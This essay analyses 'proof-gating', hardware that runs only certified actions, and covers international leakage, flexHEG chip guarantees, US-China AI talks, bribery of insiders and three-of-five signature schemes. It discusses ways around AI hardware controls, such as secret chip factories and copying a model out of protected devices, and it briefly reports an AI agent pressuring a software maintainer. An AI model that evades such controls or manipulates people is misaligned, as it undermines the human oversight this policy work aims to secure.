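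In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship, and repeated detentions can get it banned from the region's ports. Inspectors apply the main safety conventions even to ships from countries that haven't ratified them, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in one of those countries.

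This has worked fairly well. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now on the European inspectors' list of better-performing flags, presumably because shipowners don't want a flag that gets their ships detained. Under proof-gating, member states could likewise require a working checker in every drone or robot that enters their territory, whoever made it.

But inspectors can check only ships that use their ports. Since Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried it to buyers elsewhere and avoided ports where they might be inspected. They still pass close to European coasts, where a spill would reach the beaches. An ungated laboratory in a non-member state is in a similar position, but it has even less need to enter places where member states could inspect it.

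### Carbon leakage and the EU's border charge

Economists have estimated leakage from carbon pricing. If one country makes its steelworks pay for their emissions, production may move to a country that doesn't. In a 2014 review of 25 modelling studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that most estimates of the leakage rate were between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. With a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6 percent.

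Those are forecasts from economic models. Studies of the EU carbon market's actual effects have mostly found little or no leakage, but the carbon price was low for years and many factories got most of their permits free. These studies are therefore poor evidence about a strict mandate.

The EU's carbon border charge took full effect in January 2026. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium and several other products must pay for the emissions from making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Most importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt. The European Commission expected the exemption to spare about 90 percent of importers while covering 99 percent of the emissions.

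Proof-gating couldn't copy that exemption, because one synthesizer weighs much less than 50 tonnes and might be enough for a catastrophe. A leakage rate of 6 percent is good for the climate, because each tonne of carbon does about the same small amount of damage wherever it comes from, but the same rate could be terrible for controlling engineered viruses. Members would also need to ban ungated machines rather than charge for them, since an importer could pay the charge and still bring one in.

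### Making certification a condition of sale

A ban on uncertified imports could persuade foreign manufacturers to install checkers even if their governments never joined. If a company in a non-member state sells 10,000 drones a year, 7,000 of them in member states, it has to put checkers in those 7,000 or lose most of its business. At $50 per checker, equipping the other 3,000 would cost $150,000 a year. The company will do this if a separate production line for ungated drones would cost more. Its home country will then get certified drones without passing a law, so the leakage rate for drones could even be negative.

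The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It restricted members' trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund later helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. However, good substitutes existed, and no country had a strong military reason to keep making those chemicals.

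The drone calculation also assumes that ungated drones don't sell for more than gated ones. A buyer who wants an ungated drone might pay several hundred dollars extra, which would make the second production line worthwhile. A manufacturer with a large enough home market could ignore the ban, and a government could order a manufacturer to keep making ungated machines for its army.

Omohundro suggests that websites and robot makers reject any AI without a provenance record, which is a private form of the same condition. This would help against foreign hosting because it would apply to an AI wherever it ran. However, it would work only at companies that agreed to check, and a non-member state could have its own websites and robot makers.

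### Hardware that rivals can both check

A rival government might stay out because it doesn't trust the checker. China would have good reason to worry about filling its data centres with sealed American chips that might contain a back door, and the US would feel the same about Chinese ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says there may also be no organisation that all sides would trust to look deeply into their AI programmes.

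*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a technical memo, proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor. The chip would run only instructions that had passed through that processor. Several governments would set the rules jointly, and an update might need signatures from more than one of them. Opening the case would permanently disable the device. The goal is for every government to be confident that no other can break the rules on its own.

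The memo presents proof-gated hardware as a way to avoid central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. But a footnote leaves detecting chip factories and securing the assembly chain out of scope. Without those safeguards, a government could accept the rules for its declared chips and use a secret factory to build others that lack the mechanism.

The following year, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) began a fuller three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency, with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In the last part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) bring back much of the oversight that the memo's plan was meant to avoid. They call for an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and suggest stationing a representative of each major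 bloc at the production sites. This plan is more believable than the memo's, but a suspicious government would have to agree to much more.

Aarne and Petrie's most interesting idea is for blocs that can't agree on a single trusted design. Each bloc would build its own version of the checking processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock unless the two gave matching outputs. A back door in an American processor, for example, couldn't let a forbidden program through, because the Chinese one would still block it, and vice versa. One bloc's tamper-proof case could also go inside the other's. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they didn't expect the two to collude. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

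Using two processors, one from each bloc, protects against wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. If either bloc hid a trigger that made its processor give the wrong answer, the outputs would stop matching and the other bloc's chips would lock. Aarne and Petrie recognise a similar danger in a different design, where one bloc alone makes the processor for the other. A government that depended on its data centres in a crisis might prefer no agreement to the risk of such a lockout.

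They also propose testing about one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If someone slips *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63 percent for 1,000 devices, 10 percent for 100 and 0.1 percent for one. That is useful against a government that wants to train a large model in secret, because it needs many chips. It is nearly useless against a government that wants to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, for which, as Aarne and Petrie note, one compromised device may be enough. They propose several other layers of security, so sampling wouldn't have to catch everything.

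Even perfect proof-gated hardware would solve only the problem of distrust. It would let governments that want limits rely on each other's promises, but it would give a government that doesn't want limits no reason to accept them.

### Trusted results from untrusted countries

Omohundro also argues that provable contracts can deliver trusted results from "untrusted hardware in untrusted countries." This is correct but concerns a different problem.

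Suppose a company in a member state needs software for a water pump and sends a specification to an AI in a non-member state. The foreign data centre returns a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The company checks the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't matter who owns the data centre or what goals the AI had. Omohundro adds that the hardware that checks and uses the result must still be secure, so the company needs a trustworthy computer of its own. Some kinds of proof would let the data centre keep its methods secret.

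All of this protects the company that uses the program. It doesn't restrict the data centre, which could spend the next hour designing a virus for another customer, who wouldn't ask for a proof of safety.

Cheap, reliable proofs might increase leakage. Companies now have good reason not to buy software from an AI they distrust in a country they distrust. If proofs removed that reason, more companies would send work abroad, and their payments would help to build ungated data centres. Members could prevent this by requiring proof that the foreign hardware was certified as well as proof that the result was correct, but they would then still need hardware they could trust.

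### Where the US and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most for AI chips, have begun to talk about AI. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported in September that they had just held their first dialogue on it. They have since announced three things, none of which is an agreement about hardware.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Form |
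|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Texts published by both governments |
| 20 November | Humans will stay involved in military decisions that use AI | An American official's account of the leaders' meeting |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Remarks by President Trump |

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on the September agreement. They are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither mentions chips or verification. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would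 be useful, but it wouldn't let either side check what the other is running.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The agreement isn't in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In China's vaguer official account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". KJZZ reports that Trump gave no details of what the joint guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

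The planned US-China incident channel could help with harm that crosses borders, because a government that learns quickly of a runaway AI or a cyberattack has more time to respond. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules making their own AI companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

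The US is trying to keep its best chips away from China. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they have ordered few while China builds up its own chip industry. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November restrictions. A Chinese economist quoted in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, thought the US wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead.

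Those two aims conflict over hardware. Aarne and Petrie's double processor requires each side to contribute parts to the other's most important chips, but export controls give China a strong reason to avoid foreign parts. Trump seemed to accept this when he said that if the US doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

### How many states would be enough?

The main suppliers at the manufacturing chokepoints for AI accelerators are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the US, so those four could put a checker in most new accelerators even if other states did not take part. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could still get small amounts of ungoverned computing power, but think this would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models.

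Partial restraint may also be worth having. Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that an American pause in AI development would be unstable because China or others could use it to gain an advantage. A commenter replied that a pause in one country still means fewer people working on a technology that might kill everyone, and that a temporary solution can still buy time. The reply is reasonable if other countries don't speed up in response. Even if they do, a pause by one country helps as long as leakage, the share of the paused work that other countries make up, stays below 100 percent.

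This may not last, according to the memo, because governments that aren't confident everyone is following the rules will keep worrying about who can release more powerful AI first. A member that sees China approaching its level could then demand exemptions for its own companies, or leave. Aarne and Petrie likewise write that most practical goals need some assurance that all relevant actors everywhere are complying. The four-state coalition leaves out China, the one country that already makes its own AI chips in quantity and has companies training advanced models on them. The coalition could probably limit frontier AI for a few years, but after that it would need China to take part.

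A small coalition would not be enough for DNA synthesizers, because an attacker needs only one machine and can travel to it. But most governments that stayed out would probably do so because of the cost and trouble, and members could pay for that. If non-member states had 1,000 ungated synthesizers and a gated replacement cost $100,000 (both numbers are guesses), members could exchange them all for $100 million. That is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic, and the offer resembles the help with civilian technology that made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attractive. It would not persuade a government that wanted to keep its old machines for a weapons programme.

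## Can the people who guard the safeguards be bribed, coerced or deceived?

A country that gated every DNA synthesizer on its territory would still have to trust the people who approve what the machines make. Bribes, threats and lies have all worked on people in similar jobs. Requiring several people to approve each dangerous action makes such attacks much harder, as long as the same bribe, threat or lie wouldn't work on all of them.

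### The jobs that hardware leaves to people

Tegmark and Omohundro see the danger of "persuasion, bribery or blackmail" as a reason to let hardware decide instead of people. Their example is a nuclear launch, which today depends on soldiers following classified manuals. They don't want to give that power to an AI either.

Omohundro adds that even people who can't be bribed think too slowly, and take in too little information, to supervise a complex AI. He would instead have people set the rules for the control loop, and suggests that bodies such as NIST, the American standards institute, could write contracts for many users to share.

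His plan would still leave people with at least six jobs.

| Job | What a corrupt person could do | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule writer | Leave a loophole in a specification | Every device under that rule |
| Voter on rule changes | Help to pass a harmful update | Every device that accepts the update |
| Key holder | Sign a forbidden order | Every device that trusts the key |
| Certifier | Approve a product with no working checker | Every unit of that product |
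| Factory worker | Load a false key or hide a back door | One batch |
| Installer or repairer | Disconnect the checker | One at a time |

Rule writers could do the most damage, but other people can read a published rule and look for loopholes. A bad order signed by a key holder is harder to spot among thousands of good ones. Corrupt certifiers are especially dangerous because they can issue genuine certificates, which are worth more to a criminal than fakes.

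Companies can also influence rule writers without breaking the law. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that corporations have become increasingly good at regulatory capture, or getting a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. They write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. The meta-contracts they propose could guarantee that everyone followed the voting procedure for a new rule, but not that the voters had honest reasons.

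### Bribes at AT&T and Coinbase

A fraud at the American phone company AT&T closely parallels the bribery of a key holder. AT&T sold phones at a discount and locked them to its network until customers met certain conditions. Some employees could have the company's system unlock a phone, so a criminal could bribe one of them instead of breaking the lock.

In the summer of 2012, a Pakistani man named Muhammad Fahd contacted an AT&T call centre employee through Facebook under a false name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* describes how he offered the employee large sums to unlock phones and recruit colleagues. The recruits set up sham businesses so that the bribes would look like payment for real services. After AT&T tightened its unlocking system in the spring of 2013, Fahd had the employees install malicious software,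 which eventually let him unlock phones himself from Pakistan. The scheme unlocked 1,900,033 phones and cost AT&T about $201 million. A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison.

The bribes were small compared with the damage. Prosecutors said he paid one insider $428,500 over five years (U.S. Department of Justice, *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited*, 2019). That is about 0.2 percent of AT&T's loss. Other insiders seem to have been paid much less. An AT&T lawsuit reported by Engadget (2015) alleged that call-centre staff received $2,000 every two weeks and made between $10,500 and $20,000 each.

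AT&T noticed the scheme in September 2013, more than a year after Fahd's first approach. Vice's *AT&T sues ex workers for using malware* reports that the company saw a surge of unlock requests under three employees' credentials, some only milliseconds apart. AT&T dismissed some of the people involved, but the remaining recruits helped Fahd install new tools. Prosecutors said the recruiting went on until 2017.

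Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, had a similar problem with its customer support agents, who needed access to customers' records for their work. Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that criminals offered agents outside the US cash to copy names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The bribes made deception easier, because the criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money. The data wasn't enough to break into Coinbase's vaults.

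Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, traced part of the leak to TaskUs, a contractor with a service centre in Indore, India. A source told them TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, so a bribe equal to a year's pay would have cost at most $8,400. TaskUs identified two people who had taken data and said the criminals involved had also reached other contractors. It laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase at the centre. The thieves got data on more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase expected the breach to cost it $180 million to $400 million.

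Months before a $20 million ransom demand arrived in May 2025, Coinbase's monitoring had caught staff opening records without a business reason, according to BeyondMachines' *Coinbase reports data breach caused by support agents* (2025). At both companies, the insiders were detected because they did things their work didn't require. A key holder who signed one dangerous DNA order among a thousand harmless ones would be much harder to detect.

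### Thefts from nuclear sites

Nuclear sites screen their staff far more carefully than call centres do, but insiders have still stolen from them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material that investigators have been able to reconstruct. The unexplained cases probably involved insiders too, because the material disappeared without anyone noticing. Undetected thefts by outsiders are unlikely to explain the pattern, since an armed raid would be harder to hide than a quiet theft by an insider.

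In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee at a Russian plant, stole 1.5 kg of bomb-grade uranium, enriched to 90 percent. He took it in amounts small enough to fall within the plant's allowance for normal losses, so the accounts didn't show a theft. Police caught him by luck when they arrested acquaintances of his for stealing batteries. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, but Russia's security service said it had stopped them.

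A background check wouldn't necessarily have stopped Smirnov, because many insiders become criminals only after years in the job. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), Sagan pointed out that insider incidents are unlikely on any given day but very likely over a long period. If a site has a 2 percent chance of a serious incident each year, its chance of at least one over 30 years is about 45 percent.

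Experts who understand the danger can also be the threat. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before a trial, so no court tested the evidence. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did it to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would have helped his work, and didn't intend to kill many people. A body that approved DNA sequences would have to recruit people with similar expertise.

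### Can extra guards make a site less safe?

Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that hiring more guards, an obvious response to such cases, can backfire. Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons in *How a System Backfires*.

The first is common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every backup at once. An extra aircraft engine helps if another engine stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. An extra guard might likewise help a thief. In a database of guarded non-nuclear sites that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts.

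Sagan's second reason is that people shirk when they expect someone else to act. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms. Guards inside the building heard them hammering on its wall before dawn, but assumed it was construction work and didn't check. Shirking wasn't the only cause, since frequent false alarms and broken cameras also contributed.

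The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation to test all three. Common-mode error made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation didn't cause a failure by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to an insider. The simulation's assumptions come mostly from Sagan's own hypotheses, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not how often these effects occur at real sites.

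In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that a larger force also makes it possible to require two people for any critical task. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

The two views are compatible, as a calculation shows. Suppose each guard has a 0.5 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With 20 guards, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 9.5 percent, and with 100 it is 39 percent. If any guard can open the vault alone, the larger force is much riskier. But if the 100 guards work in 50 fixed pairs, and a theft needs both members of a pair, the chance that both members of at least one pair are corrupt is only about 0.1 percent.

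### Requiring three signatures out of five

A proof-gated machine can enforce this kind of rule automatically. A synthesizer's specification could require each sequence to carry valid signatures from any three of five named key holders. If only two had signed, no valid proof would exist, so the machine wouldn't run.

Cryptographers can also divide one key among five people so that any three can use it. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the curve. Any three people can work out the parabola from their points, but with only two points, every secret is still possible. Newer schemes let three people produce a signature without assembling the whole key in one place, where somebody could steal it.

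Let *p* be the chance that an attacker can corrupt any one key holder, and suppose that the five cases are independent. The safeguard fails if he corrupts at least three, which has the probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, and five ways to choose four. At *p* = 0.1, the terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.9 percent. The table compares this with other rules.

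| Chance of corrupting each person | One key holder | Any one of five can sign | Three of five must sign | All five must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |

The three-of-five rule works very well when people are hard to corrupt. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of corrupting each person, the rule is no better than a single key holder, and above 50 percent it is worse. Adding people doesn't help at that point if the rule still needs only a majority. At 60 percent, the attacker succeeds 68 percent of the time against three of five and about 83 percent of the time against 11 of 21.

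Requiring all five signatures makes a forbidden order harder to approve, but it also holds up honest ones. If each key holder is available 95 percent of the time, all five are available only 77 percent of the time, while at least three are available 99.9 percent of the time. The all-five rule would also let an attacker who wanted to stop vaccine research block every order by corrupting one key holder, whereas he would need to corrupt three if any three signatures were enough.

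### One cause that corrupts several people

All these figures hold only if corrupting one key holder makes it no easier to corrupt the next, but real key holders often share an employer, a threat or a belief. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, none of the nuclear security experts rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database.

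Let *c* be the chance that a single cause corrupts all five key holders together, and let *q* be the chance of corrupting each separately if it doesn't. If F(*q*) is the three-of-five formula above, the total chance of failure is

*c* + (1 − *c*)F(*q*).

Suppose each person's overall chance of corruption stays at 10 percent. If *c* is 1 percent, the chance of failure rises from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. If *c* is 5 percent, it rises to 5.1 percent, about six times the original figure. Almost all of that 5.1 percent comes from the common cause, so hiring more key holders exposed to the same cause would barely reduce it.

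A shared employer is the simplest common cause. If all five work for one ministry, a corrupt minister can order them to sign and can replace anyone who refuses, so their five signatures give little more protection than the minister's alone.

In 2004, thieves used threats to defeat a two-person rule at Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as policemen, took their families hostage and forced both men to help, then escaped with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check can stop an employee from trying to protect his family.

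Shared beliefs can have the same effect. In June 1984 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an army operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Her officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her home, but she refused because it would look like discrimination. That October, two of them conspired to kill her. One was a longtime favourite and the other had only recently joined her guard, so they didn't have experience in the job in common. A rule that no single group of friends or colleagues can supply a majority is easier to defend than excluding people by religion, which would have punished many loyal guards for the crime of two.

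One deception can also fool several honest people if they rely on the same computer system. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. The money was in a wallet that required several people to approve transfers. The hackers had tampered with the software that displayed transactions, so the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer and approved a different one. Five biosafety officials who read DNA orders in the same program could be deceived in the same way.

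A regulator could reduce these common causes by choosing key holders from different employers, cities and countries, and giving them screens and software from different suppliers. But each choice makes approval slower and more expensive.

### How persuasive is AI?

The probability of corrupting each person could rise if AI systems become more persuasive than people. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), 900 participants debated social and political questions online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

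GPT-4 is now an old model. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result is more relevant to corruption because it involves a costly action as well as an opinion.

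Attackers can also use deceptive emails. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test phishing messages to 101 volunteers. When an AI did all the research and writing, 54 percent clicked the link, the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary spam. The groups were small, and it is easier to get someone to click a link than to sign a virus order. But a password stolen this way could still be the first step towards a forged approval.

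None of these experiments measured whether an AI could persuade a trained official to commit a crime. A donor risks a few dollars, but a key holder risks prison and perhaps many deaths, so a threefold advantage in fundraising does not imply a threefold advantage in bribery. If it did, the chance of corrupting each person would rise from 10 to 30 percent, and the chance of defeating a three-of-five rule from 0.9 to 16 percent. Small improvements in persuasion could weaken such rules quickly, especially if an AI can recruit at scale.

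Attempts outside the laboratory don't always work. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed a software maintainer to agree to a request, and the maintainer refused. Human attackers had more success with XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems use. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work while other accounts complained that the project's tired maintainer was too slow. The maintainer gave Jia Tan authority over the project, and Jia Tan hid a back door in it. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 because logins were taking half a second too long.

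The XZ case is partly encouraging for proof-gating, because a back door would be harder to hide in a proof checker of a few hundred lines. But the case also shows how patient flattery and pressure can get someone a trusted position without a bribe. The people who maintain the specifications would need protection from these tactics as much as the people who hold the keys.

### Making corruption harder

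Most organisations that worry about insiders rely on a mix of separated duties, rotation, openness and reports from colleagues. In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005) recommend separation of duties and least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. In a proof-gated regime, the person who writes a rule shouldn't approve it, and the company that installs a checker shouldn't inspect its own work.

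The inspectors also need to be independent in practice. At Y-12, years before the protesters got in, managers at the site's security company told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding" in these exercises, and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. A certifier who is paid only when a product passes has a similar reason to make the test easy.

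Even honest inspectors can miss tampering if they rely on one sign of it. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper seal in which testers defeated every type, using methods that the usual inspections would have missed. This took them about five minutes on average. Inspectors would do better to test whether the machine refuses a forbidden command than to look for an unbroken seal.

Rotating approvers gives an attacker less time to win someone's trust. Choosing them at random for each order is a stronger safeguard. Suppose a computer picks five approvers from a pool of 50 shortly before each decision. With a fixed panel, an attacker would need to corrupt only three people. With random selection, an attacker who has corrupted five of the 50 has about a 0.5 percent chance that at least three are on the panel, and would need to corrupt 25 for an even chance. If he could keep resubmitting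 the order, those five would give him an even chance of success after about 145 attempts, so a refusal has to count against the next attempt.

Moving staff between workplaces can backfire if their records don't follow them. The US Army kept detailed personal files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved. In 2009 Major Nidal Hasan's superiors, who had heard him defend suicide bombers, let him transfer to Fort Hood, Texas, with a positive evaluation. He killed 13 people there that November. Bunn and Sagan say the army has a phrase, "packaged for export", for giving weak officers good reviews so that another base will take them.

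Public logs can make a secret signature much less useful. Chrome and Safari, for example, generally reject a website's security certificate unless the issuer has submitted it to public logs, where the site's owner can look for certificates they never requested. A synthesizer could likewise require proof that an approval had been in a public log for several days. The log could contain only a hash and the signers' names, to avoid revealing a dangerous sequence. Key holders could then spot signatures they hadn't given, although outsiders couldn't judge whether a genuine approval was wise.

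The week-long waiting period would also help against threats. Kidnappers would have to hold three families for the whole week without anyone noticing, and a key holder who escaped could cancel the approval. Honest laboratories could usually tolerate the delay because DNA orders are seldom urgent, but it would be dangerous if a laboratory needed DNA to respond to an outbreak. A waiting period would not work for a circuit breaker, which has to act within milliseconds.

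Colleagues often notice warning signs before an insider attacks. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan discuss, the behaviour of 97 percent of the insiders had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but their organisations ignored the signs. The figure overstates how easy it is to predict sabotage, because many people behave oddly at work and never attack anything. Even so, confidential reporting and protection from retaliation would make such warnings harder to ignore.

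Whistleblowing works especially well when a rule requires several signatures, because the attacker has to approach more people. If one person in ten accepts a bribe, an attacker who needs three signatures must approach about 30 people. If each of the 27 who refuse has a one-in-ten chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is about 6 percent. Fahd reduced this risk at AT&T by paying early recruits to find colleagues who were likely to accept. A regulator can discourage such recruiting by offering rewards for reports of bribery. After its breach, Coinbase offered $20 million for help in catching the thieves, but a smaller reward offered before an agent accepted the first bribe might have done more good.

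## Does a partly enforced regime still reduce risk?

Even with careful enforcement, some old machines, foreign chips and corrupt officials would remain, leaving some routes to harm open. The regime would probably still stop many attackers, especially those with little money or skill. It would do much less against a determined group that can switch routes, and one such group may be enough to cause a harm such as an engineered pandemic.

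### The cheapest route left open

Suppose an attacker could cause some harm by using an old ungated machine for $2,000, buying a smuggled one for $10,000, or bribing an official for $50,000. If he knows about all three routes, his cost is the lowest of the three, or in general

C = min *c*(*r*), taken over all routes *r*.

Now suppose a mandate raises the cost of using an old machine from $2,000 to $1 million. The attacker buys a smuggled machine for $10,000 instead, so their cost rises only fivefold even though using an old machine has become 500 times more expensive. Spending more to restrict old machines would not raise the attacker's cost further until smuggled machines also became more expensive.

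Tegmark and Omohundro quote a YouTube lock-picker's statement of the weakest-link view: "Security is only as good as its weakest link." They were arguing that hardware needs a proof of security to withstand a superintelligent attacker, but the point applies equally to gaps in a regime's coverage.

### Attackers with different budgets

On the cost-raising view, closing the cheapest route is worthwhile because many attackers can't afford the next one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be attackers, 600 have between $2,000 and $10,000 to spend, 300 have between $10,000 and $50,000, and 100 have more than $50,000 but less than $1 million.

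| Routes raised to $1 million | Cheapest route left | Attackers who can afford it | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Old machines | $10,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Old and smuggled machines | $50,000 | 100 | 900 |
| All three | $1 million | 0 | 1,000 |

So the measure that raised one attacker's cost by only $8,000 stops 600 of these 1,000 attackers. If half of the remaining 400 knew only about old machines and no other route, it would stop 800. But these numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If all 1,000 attackers had $20,000 and knew every route, closing the cheapest one would stop nobody.

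Stopping 60 percent of attackers also doesn't necessarily cut the risk by 60 percent. If a single success is a catastrophe, the risk is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. The table shows this for two assumptions about each remaining attacker's annual chance of success.

| Attackers left | Chance of a catastrophe if each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
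| 400 | 33% | 98% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |

When the attackers are mostly incompetent, closing the first route nearly halves the risk. When the attackers are ten times more capable, closing the first route hardly changes the risk, and most of the benefit comes from closing the last routes.

### When one weak participant is enough

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares cases where shared protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, only the smallest effort, or only the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies this to computer security and illustrates it with city walls. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on its lowest point. If a city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

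Coverage under a proof-gating regime is mostly a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one country with ungated synthesizers. But one intelligence agency that discovers a plot can stop it for everyone. The general difficulty of buying an ungated machine depends on the combined work of many inspectors and customs officers.

Varian found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more participants join, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds protection very costly. For example, if each country independently has a 90 percent chance of enforcing a rule well, the chance that they all do is 35 percent for ten countries and 0.5 percent for fifty.

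Hirshleifer concluded, more hopefully, that people neglect shared protection less when the smallest effort decides the result, because each knows that nobody else can make up for their failure. In Varian's model, participants match each other's efforts until doing more stops being worthwhile for one of them. A government might therefore gate its synthesizers if it expected others to do the same, but the least interested country would still set the level for everyone. Hirshleifer found that neglect is worse when only the largest effort counts, so countries may leave the search for plots to the country with the best intelligence service.

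Varian also considers when an attacker gives up. In his model, each side compares the cost of effort with what it could gain or lose. Suppose a unit of effort costs either side $1, and a successful attack would cost the defender $100 and earn the attacker $20. The defender's ratio of cost to benefit is 0.01 and the attacker's is 0.05, so the attacker gives up. If success were worth $1,000 to the attacker, his ratio would be 0.001, and the defender would have to make the greatest effort possible. A thief may give up as the first attacker does, but a terrorist willing to die probably won't.

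### Why do most weak links go unattacked?

Attackers don't exploit every security weakness, or most internet users would have lost their savings long ago. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain that a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

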